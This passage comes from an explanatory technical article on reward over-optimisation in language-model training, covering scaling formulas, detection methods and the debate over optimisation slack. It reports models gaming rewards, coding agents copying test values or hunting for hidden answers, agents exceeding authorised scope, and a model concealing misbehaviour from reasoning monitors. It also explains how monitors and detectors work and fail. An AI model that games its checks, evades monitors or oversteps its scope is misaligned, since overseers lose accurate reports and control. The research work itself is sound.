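Because of that cost, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. This model's score was the gold reward. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, and held back 10% for validation.

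The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

The averages fit two simple formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. For best-of-n,

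R = d × (α − β d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d × (α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly that rate declines. The coefficients belong to a particular method and proxy, so an α from one formula is not comparable with an α from the other.

Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, they could keep α the same for every size and let only β vary. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

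The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the new results followed the curve. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes. They kept it because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so a fitted curve can predict the gold reward but not the gap between the gold and proxy rewards.

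### Where the curves peak

Gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. The best-of-n formula has slope α − 2βd, so its peak is at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), has slope α − β log d − β, so its peak is where log d = α/β − 1. At that point α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold reward is βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
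| KL at the peak | α² / (4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL where the whole gain is gone | 4 × KL at the peak | 7.4 × KL at the peak |

The maximum gold score for best-of-n is α²/(4β), reached at d = α/(2β). One caption in Gao and colleagues' paper incorrectly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.

An example with invented coefficients shows how gradually gold reward can go from rising to falling. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches a peak gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning reaches a peak of 1.36 at 7.39 nats.

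| KL in nats | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 7.39 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

In this example, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at about n = 1,400. At n = 60,000 it is only 7% below the peak, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion draws per question. A best-of-n sweep can therefore end before any fall is visible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, tests its reward models on 1,000 prompts with n up to 405, or 5 nats. That range was enough to show that the standard reward model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores of the three tested, but on the illustrative curve gold reward would still be rising at 5 nats.

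The reinforcement-learning peak is also hard to locate because its position depends exponentially on α/β. If the fitted β in the example were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the estimated peak would move from 7.4 to 11.5 nats. The same 10% error would move the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. A curve fitted to points well short of the peak can therefore match every observation and still put the peak in the wrong place.

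### The same shape without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation can occur even in training methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for the winning answer relative to the same ratio for the losing answer. The log of this ratio acts as an implicit reward.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's on 256 held-out posts. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods, though IPO was less prone to the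 fall. Many runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

Their explanation is that a finite set of preferences leaves the policy's behaviour on other answers undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons between A and B, with each winning once. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time satisfies this, but so does one that always gives C, which nobody rated. The policy can therefore move towards unrated answers without increasing the loss.

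Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which of these two formulas is better. Neither formula can hold at the extremes, because both eventually fall without limit and a win rate cannot go below zero.

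Each setting has only one run and no reported error bars. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small dip between neighbouring points is weak evidence of a decline. The case for a real decline is that it recurs across methods, model sizes and a second dataset.

### How much optimisation the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues observed this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K).

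In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A question makes each answer relevant with probability p. Somebody chooses the pairs to compare without knowing the question or the rewards, and the reference policy knows nothing about the rewards either. Any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within the KL budget then satisfies

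gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain separately by the budget and by the data. The budget bound comes from a standard inequality that limits how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. With normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

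Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They use the M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers completely. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. This is essentially best-of-n with n = e^K. Its gain matches the upper bound apart from a constant factor, which approaches √2 at worst when both K and the number of relevant comparisons are large. Random errors in the labels change only this constant.

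The formula implies steeply diminishing returns to data. Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.58. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit by only 5%, to 3.77. A policy can reach the limit of 3.58 only if its KL budget is at least log(601), or 6.4 nats, and a larger budget does not raise the limit.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-Nemotron family as the gold reward. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also reweighted the same answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which they call tilting.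 In some runs they added random errors that changed about a third of the labels.

They then fitted a + b × f(M) to ten proxies in each setting, with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
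| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it follows √log M or log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference between the two was not significant (p = 1.000 with exact labels), and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M predicted significantly better.

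The fits are so close because the two functions are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6. With ten points spaced evenly in √log M, as theirs were, a straight line in √log M would still fit data that followed log M exactly with an R² of 0.998. The fitted line also has a free intercept, which the theory lacks, and it leaves out p. A sharper test would need a far wider range of M or an independent estimate of p.

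Increasing M increased the amount of training and the variety of prompts as well as the number of comparisons, because each training update used 600 comparisons from two prompts. The smallest proxy had one update and the largest had 500. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the number of updates matters less than the number of comparisons. In their experiments, training on four times as many comparisons improved gold reward, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not.

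Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peak gold reward against M, not the joint formula in M and K, so the claim that the right KL budget grows with log M rests on the theory.

The theory also does not explain why gold reward should fall. For a fixed M, the upper bound rises with K until K reaches log(1 + 2pM), then stays flat. Gold reward could still fall beneath the bound, but the proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof never causes this. That proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, and raising one raises the other. Answers that nobody compared receive only the average score, so optimisation does not steer the policy towards them.

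A decline therefore also requires a proxy that scores some answers higher than the evidence justifies and an optimiser that finds them. This is the extremal failure to which Gao and colleagues attribute most of β. Slack can raise true reward only where the curve turns down. If the curve only levels off, slack saves computing power but does not protect the true reward.

### Estimating and reporting the curve

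A naive best-of-n estimate at n = 1,000 uses 1,000 answers to obtain one gold score. Nakano and colleagues describe a much less wasteful estimator, which Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues also use. Sample N answers to a question, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and sort them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The estimate for best-of-n is

Σ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] × gold(i), for i from n to N,

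where gold(i) is the gold reward of the answer in position i and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weight is the probability that answer i wins when someone draws n of the N answers at random. The sum is therefore the average result over every possible group of n answers, and it is unbiased.

Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. For best-of-2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate is 0.43. For best-of-4, the last answer gets all the weight, so the estimate is 0.1. The benefit of reusing answers therefore disappears as n approaches N, where each question again contributes a single gold score. A fall in gold reward would appear at this end of the curve, so N should be several times the largest n plotted. Neighbouring points also reuse the same answers, which makes the curve look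 smoother than the evidence warrants.

Every point needs an error bar, which should reflect the number of questions, since 8,000 answers to one question reveal little about performance on another. A simple way to calculate the error bars is the bootstrap, in which the experimenter draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the whole curve and its peak. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives an interval for each point, for the position of the peak and for the size of the fall.

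Such intervals still leave out the variation from training another proxy or another policy, which only repeated training can measure. Raychev and colleagues resampled the recorded contests between stories to get intervals for their eight comparisons, and five of those intervals exclude zero. They warn that this method leaves out the variation from new prompts, new stories and repeated training.

The highest of several noisy points tends to be above its true value, which can make a plateau look like a decline. Suppose the true curve is flat across ten points, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. On average, the highest point will be about 0.08 above the truth, so the curve will seem to fall by about 0.08 from its peak to the last point. To avoid this, an experimenter can use half the questions to locate the peak and the other half to measure the fall from it.

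The fall should be measured question by question, because differences in difficulty cancel when both policies answer the same questions. *Better Call Reward* reports 141 losses and 4 gains, which is clear evidence of a decline. It also reports that accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training. Treating those two figures as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the fall of roughly 2 to 31 points.

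A report should give the gold reward at the start, peak and end of the sweep, because the peak and the end can favour different methods. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at 803 on the gold judge's Elo scale (a rating based on pairwise wins, as in chess) but had dropped to 501 by the end of the run, at step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a lower peak but was at 542 at the same step.

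The report should also state the largest pressure tested, so that readers can judge whether the sweep stopped too soon to show the gold curve falling. The same plot should include the proxy curve and state each reward's units. If the proxy curve falls along with the gold curve, the cause may be an unstable optimiser rather than a flawed proxy.

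## Detecting over-optimisation without a score for the true reward

A team training a real model has no gold reward, so when the proxy reward climbs, the team has to judge from other evidence whether the answers are getting better. Some of that evidence is already in the training logs. The rest requires extra reward models, access to a network's internal activations, a collection of known exploits, or a second model trained to find exploits.

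### Drift in surface features

The easiest check is to record features such as average length, formatting and stock phrases alongside the reward. If the proxy is a sum of several scores, plotting each one separately also helps. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on maths problems with three scores between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the other two scores together must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted, wrong answers, but someone watching only the total would have thought it was improving.

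This method detects drift only in the features that someone recorded, and drift is not necessarily harmful. Answers got shorter here but longer in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, so an alarm on length has to detect both increases and decreases. KL divergence is usually logged too, but Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little increase in KL.

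*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simple rules separate hacked answers from ordinary ones. It reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Length alone reached 0.79 on answers from a policy that exploited a length bias. Simple rules reached only 0.63 for a policy that refused too many harmless requests and 0.58 in a synthetic over-optimisation experiment.

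A team that can query its reward model can also test it directly. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Shihab and colleagues called Evaluator Stress Tests. It alters the policy's answers during training, sometimes changing only the formatting and sometimes damaging the content. If the score changes a lot with the formatting but barely changes when the content is damaged, recent gains in reward are suspect.

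### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, score every answer with all of them and track the spread of the scores. The models tend to agree on answers like those in their training data and to disagree more on unfamiliar ones. A growing spread suggests that the policy is moving towards answers that the models can't score reliably. Some of those scores will still be right, so the spread indicates uncertainty but does not measure error.

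Checking for disagreement between reward models misses any bias that the models share, as does using a held-out reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) blame shared biases for the weak results of Adv-RM. Adv-RM uses disagreement to find bad answers and then retrains the reward model on them. With it, a Llama 3.1 policy still gamed 36.4% of coding tasks, compared with 18.4% with the researchers' own method and 56.9% with no defence. This evidence is indirect because it compares remedies rather than measuring how often an alarm based on disagreement would be wrong.

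### Changes in internal states

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token the model reads or writes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested whether the policy's hidden states differ between hacked and normal answers. For each of 100 questions, they sorted the policy's answers by hand into eight hacked and eight normal ones. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over each answer and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists pointing in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked answers, 0.75 among normal answers and 0.45 between the two groups.

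This demonstration is small, and Huang and colleagues don't report an alarm threshold or how often one would miss hacking or raise a false alarm. They use it to motivate R2M, a training method that feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model. The hacked answers may also have been easy to spot. In their illustrative case, the reward model had learned to overrate apologies, and the policy apologised until training collapsed. A search for "sorry" would have revealed this too. They found that the hidden states for the same answer differed significantly between training steps, so a threshold set early in training might stop working later.

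InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues, uses the reward model's internal representations instead. According to Wang and colleagues, it trains the reward model with an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail the network can keep about an answer. Familiar kinds of answer then occupy a compact region of the network's internal space, and over-optimised answers fall outside it. The Cluster Separation Index flags these extreme outliers as an early sign of hacking. However, it could also flag a good answer of an unfamiliar kind, and it would miss an exploit that resembles the training data.

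Energy loss, a signal from Miao and colleagues, takes less computation and needs no extra network. They found that the sum of the absolute values in the policy's final hidden states drops sharply, compared with the model before reinforcement learning, when hacking sets in. They explain that the policy has begun to ignore the question and repeat a template that scores well. If so, the signal should miss an exploit that depends on reading the question closely. Wang and colleagues warn that any signal of this kind comes under optimisation pressure once a team uses it as a training penalty or a rule for stopping.

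### Reconstructing the reward a policy acts on

IR³ needs no access to the original reward model, only answers from the policy before and after training. For each question, Beigi and colleagues mix one answer from the trained policy with four from the reference policy, and train a new network to give the trained policy's answer the highest score. Apart from a constant for each question, the ideal score is

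log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

which is the quantity that KL divergence averages. The reconstructed reward therefore reflects everything that training made more likely, whether good or bad.

To separate the two, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation with a few entries from a large learned dictionary, to split each score into contributions from many small features. They then flag every feature whose average contribution across a set of answers known to be hacked is more than two standard deviations above normal. For the policy with a length bias, this flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The alarm score is the total contribution of the flagged features.

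The AUC was 0.91 in the synthetic experiment, 0.88 for length and 0.86 for excessive refusals, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward alone. The reconstruction's rank correlation with the true training reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum.

IR³ works only after training has finished, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the hack. It is therefore better at finding more cases of a known hack than at discovering a new one.

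### Training a model to search for exploits

Adversarial Reward Auditing does not need a ready-made collection of exploits. Beigi and colleagues train a policy called the Hacker to earn high proxy reward while escaping detection, and a small network called the Auditor to detect its exploits. The Auditor takes the reward model's last internal layer as input and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. Training alternates between the two, and the Auditor also trains on old exploits so that it can still detect them.

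Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so these need to be filtered out before the Auditor learns from the rest. The filter keeps an answer if it scores well above the one people preferred and if, inside the reward model, it differs from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does.

They tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high proxy rewards.

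| Average score | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The genuine answers came from the human preference data, but exploits have to come from a trained policy, so some of the separation may reflect where the answers came from.

For three kinds of hacking (flattery, length and gaming code tests), the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. A detector with those error rates must have an average AUC of at least 0.88, but the reported average for the same language model is 0.82. The two results must come from different sets of answers, and the error rates probably give the more favourable picture of the Auditor.

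The Auditor also transfers poorly to some unfamiliar exploits. Its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 when it was trained on flattery and tested on length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test involved code. It needs a fixed reward model whose internals can be inspected. Beigi and colleagues also warn that it may miss failures that come from the preference data, a weakness that also undermines disagreement.

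### Visible and held-out tests for coding agents

For coding agents, the proxy is often a set of automated tests, which anyone can inspect. The simplest check is to hide some tests and see whether solutions that pass the visible tests also pass the hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a written specification and visible tests that exercise each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates is the measure of hacking. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remained, and it was larger for smaller models.

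The gap mixes cheating with honest mistakes. A weak programmer who tries hard will also write code that handles each feature alone but breaks when features interact, which might be why smaller models have larger gaps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. In its experiments on programming problems, a monitor reads each solution together with both sets of tests and flags code that copies values from the visible tests or returns a fixed answer to pass them. The hacking rate is the number of confirmed cheats divided by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests.

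The result depends heavily on the definition used. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 solutions, of which 400 pass the visible tests and 340 also pass the hidden ones. Of the 60 that pass only the visible tests, 20 contain copied answers and 40 have ordinary bugs. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is 6 percentage points, the rate as *Countdown-Code* defines it is 5% (20 of 400), and the share of all submissions that contain copied answers is 2%.

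Monitors can also read the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe one experiment in which a language model caught subtle exploits more reliably when it compared a batch of honest and suspect runs than when it judged each run alone. The written reasoning is less dependable than the actions, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw without mentioning it there.

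### Planted exploits and impossible tasks

An evaluator can avoid relying on a monitor's judgement by planting a known vulnerability and using software to detect whether an agent exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in each of 89 coding environments and includes 2,225 recorded runs. The benchmark can show that an agent exploits the planted vulnerability, but it may not detect a different exploit that the agent finds itself.

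Another kind of trap is a task with no legitimate solution, so any pass must come from cheating. A related design keeps the problem solvable but puts the stored answer out of reach, then counts attempts to find it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used this design with problems from software repositories, and nearly every model tested tried to recover the answer. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some inspected the version-control system's stored files, and some searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

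AI companies now publish results from similar tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An online digest of the card gives the rates on two pages, *Reward Hacking* and *Section 4a*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from a new test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Both companies have since released newer models.

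| Model | What counts | Measured over | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% (37.5% when told not to hack) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% (20.0% when told not to hack) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking | Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% (31.6% when told not to hack) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% (3.8% when told not to hack) |
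| Claude Mythos Preview | Flagged attempts to gain extra access | Training episodes | About 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | Going beyond the authorised target | Difficult or impossible tasks | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | Difficult or impossible tasks | 0% |

The companies used different tasks and counted different behaviour, so this table does not show that GPT-6 Astra hacks less than Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview alone has rates from 0.2% to 37.5%, depending on the task and which behaviour is counted. Telling it not to hack nearly halved its rate on the coding problems. Gui's results show that difficulty also affects the rate, so a laboratory that chooses harder tasks will tend to report more hacking. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 3%.

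Comparing models from the same company is safer but still needs care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its safety scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because the graders, data and policies change. In the card's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as another of the limits on its results.

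A newer model isn't guaranteed to be better either. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

### When most alarms are false

Impossible tasks make hacking common, and laboratory tests of detectors often use equal numbers of hacked and honest answers. In ordinary training, hacking may be rare, and even a good detector will then raise mostly false alarms. If h is the share of answers that are hacked, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the share of alarms that are false is

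f(1 − h) / [ f(1 − h) + (1 − m)h ].

Take the Auditor's reported error rates for code, with f = 5.6% and m = 5.2%, and suppose it checks 10,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are hacked | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 559 | 97% |
| 2% | 190 | 549 | 74% |
| 20% | 1,896 | 448 | 19% |
| 50% | 4,740 | 280 | 6% |

The top row uses the rate at which monitors flagged Mythos Preview's attempts to gain extra access during training. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 30 flagged answers for each real hack. For half the flagged answers to be real hacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.6% to 0.19%.

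One remedy is to search for hacks where they are likely to be common. Among the highest-scoring answers that Beigi and colleagues examined from code training, 303 were exploits and only 2 were genuine. Nearly every answer that a detector flagged in such a group would be an actual exploit.

Another approach is to compare the overall alarm rate between policies instead of examining individual alarms. With no hacking, the Auditor would flag 5.6% of answers. If 2% were hacked, it would flag 7.4%, and 10,000 answers from each policy would easily be enough to detect the difference. If 0.2% were hacked, it would flag 5.8%, and samples of that size could not distinguish the increase from chance. The comparison also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays constant, but honest answers may change during training too, and the detector may flag the new ones more often.

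### Why an alarm does not locate the peak

A confirmed alarm establishes that the policy is using an exploit. It does not establish that true reward has started to fall, because the policy's other answers may still be improving. If hacked answers have average true reward b and the others have average true reward q, the overall average is

(1 − h) × q + h × b.

A detector estimates h at best. The peak also depends on q and b, as this invented run shows.

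| Hacked share, h | True reward of other answers, q | Average if hacks are worth 0.2 | Average if hacks are worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 15% | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 30% | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 1.35 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

A perfect detector would give the same readings whether hacked answers are nearly worthless or merely padded, but the best checkpoint differs between the two cases. If a hacked answer is nearly worthless, like code that only prints the expected results, the best of these checkpoints has 5% hacking and the last is worse than the starting point. If a hacked answer is merely padded, the best checkpoint has 15% hacking and even the last is better than the starting point.

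Beigi and colleagues saw similar variety in practice, using separate measures of true performance. When the flaw was a length bias, true performance peaked early and then declined. With flattery, true performance tracked the proxy for much of the run, then diverged from it. In the coding tasks, it fell sharply below the reference policy's level soon after the model found the exploit.

True reward can also fall without triggering an alarm if the policy exploits a bias that the reward models share with the detector's training data. To find where true reward peaks, a team still has to estimate how good the answers are, for instance by paying people to rate a sample from several checkpoints.

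## Defining slack and designing a test of it

A team that cannot tell where true reward peaks can still choose to optimise less than it could. Much of the debate about whether this helps is in forum posts and essays, which rarely define slack precisely enough to test it.

### Arguments for and against slack

A short 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, argues that an agent with a utility function (a score for every state of the world) has no slack, because it pursues only the highest-scoring state. An agent that accepted a wide range of states would have less reason to deceive its creators, and some of those states might be good for people.

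One commenter replied with the extreme case of an AI that assigns a utility of 3 to every possible outcome. It has no incentive either to trick people or to avoid tricking them. Its behaviour depends entirely on the tie-breaker, the code that picks among options it rates equally. A proposal for slack therefore has to specify how the agent chooses among acceptable options. In their proof about catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues have the agent take whichever tied option comes first in a fixed list.

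A rule that accepts any good-enough option permits restraint but does not require it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that may adopt any plan with at least a 95% chance of getting one car painted pink. The AI may therefore also adopt a plan that requires enormous effort to raise that chance to 99.999999%.

Carlsmith's *On "slack" in training* (2023) treats slack as a property of training rather than of the agent's goal. Training has little slack if it relentlessly pushes the model towards maximum reward, and a lot if it may still produce a model that earns less reward than it could. Carlsmith leans towards less slack, because it leaves less uncertainty about what kind of model training will produce. If human raters sometimes reward dishonest answers, slack lets the model be more honest than the reward requires, but it also lets the model depart from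 the reward in any other direction. Carlsmith thinks counting on the departure to be a good one smacks of wishful thinking.

Reducing slack does not fix a flawed reward either. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns reward for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model whose goal is to collect anything made of gold earns as much reward as one whose goal is to collect coins, no matter how strongly training optimises for reward. Distinguishing the two would require more varied environments.

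Another argument for restraint comes from overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. Standard remedies include penalties, added noise, early stopping and smaller models, all of which have counterparts among the kinds of slack. But developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on real examples they have set aside, whereas a team training on a proxy usually has no such sample of the true reward. Very large networks also often overfit less than medium-sized ones, so the analogy does not always support restraint.

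The main practical objection to slack is that it could make a model less useful. In the forum post *Do mesa-optimization problems correlate with low-slack?*, sudo (2022) asked whether slack makes a flawed objective less dangerous but also makes it harder to ensure that a model pursues its objective at all. The only reply was that AI can do interesting things because it optimises hard, so handicapping that optimisation would sacrifice too much.

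Experiments can test some of these claims. If slack helps, it should raise the gold reward. If Carlsmith is right about uncertainty, training runs that differ only in their random seed should vary more as slack increases. If slack sacrifices a lot of performance, it should noticeably lower the gold reward whenever the proxy is accurate.

### Five kinds of slack and their units

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes capping optimisation according to how reliable the proxy is. A commenter replied that almost any method of restraint is the best response to some worst case, so the useful question is which method suits the problems people face in practice. Answering it requires distinguishing the methods because, as Wahi points out, different constraints control different quantities, and their guarantees depend on the quantity controlled.

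To measure slack, an experimenter has to state both what was available and what the designer used. For example, a run with no slack might last 1,000 steps and end 16 nats from the reference policy.

**Unused KL budget** is the distance from the reference policy, in nats, that the designer could have allowed but did not. If the designer could have allowed 16 nats, a limit of 4 leaves 12 unused.

**Unused training** is the number of steps not run. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the step count, so stopping after 500 steps leaves the policy at about 4 nats.

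**Value slack** is the amount of proxy reward that the agent may give up relative to the best it could get. It is measured in the proxy's own units, which mean little outside one experiment, so it helps to divide by the standard deviation of the proxy reward among reference answers. If those rewards follow a normal distribution, the √(2K) bound from earlier limits a policy 16 nats from the reference to a gain of 5.7 standard deviations. Giving up half of that gain allows the policy to stay at 4 nats but doesn't force it to, because a policy at 16 nats also meets the lower target. This is a numerical example of the tie-breaker objection.

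**Sampling slack** means choosing at random among the top fraction q of reference answers, ranked by proxy reward, instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea under the name quantilization, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) calls q the leniency. At q = 1 the policy is the reference policy, and in the limit as q approaches 0 it always takes the best answer. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If no answers tie on proxy reward, this is the same as redrawing from the reference policy until an answer clears a threshold, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/q).

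Replacing best-of-64 with a random choice from the top 1/64 increases the optimisation pressure, even if the aim is to add slack. The random choice has a KL of log 64, or 4.16 nats. Best-of-64 has a KL of only 3.17 nats, because the winner of 64 draws falls outside the top 1/64 about 36% of the time.

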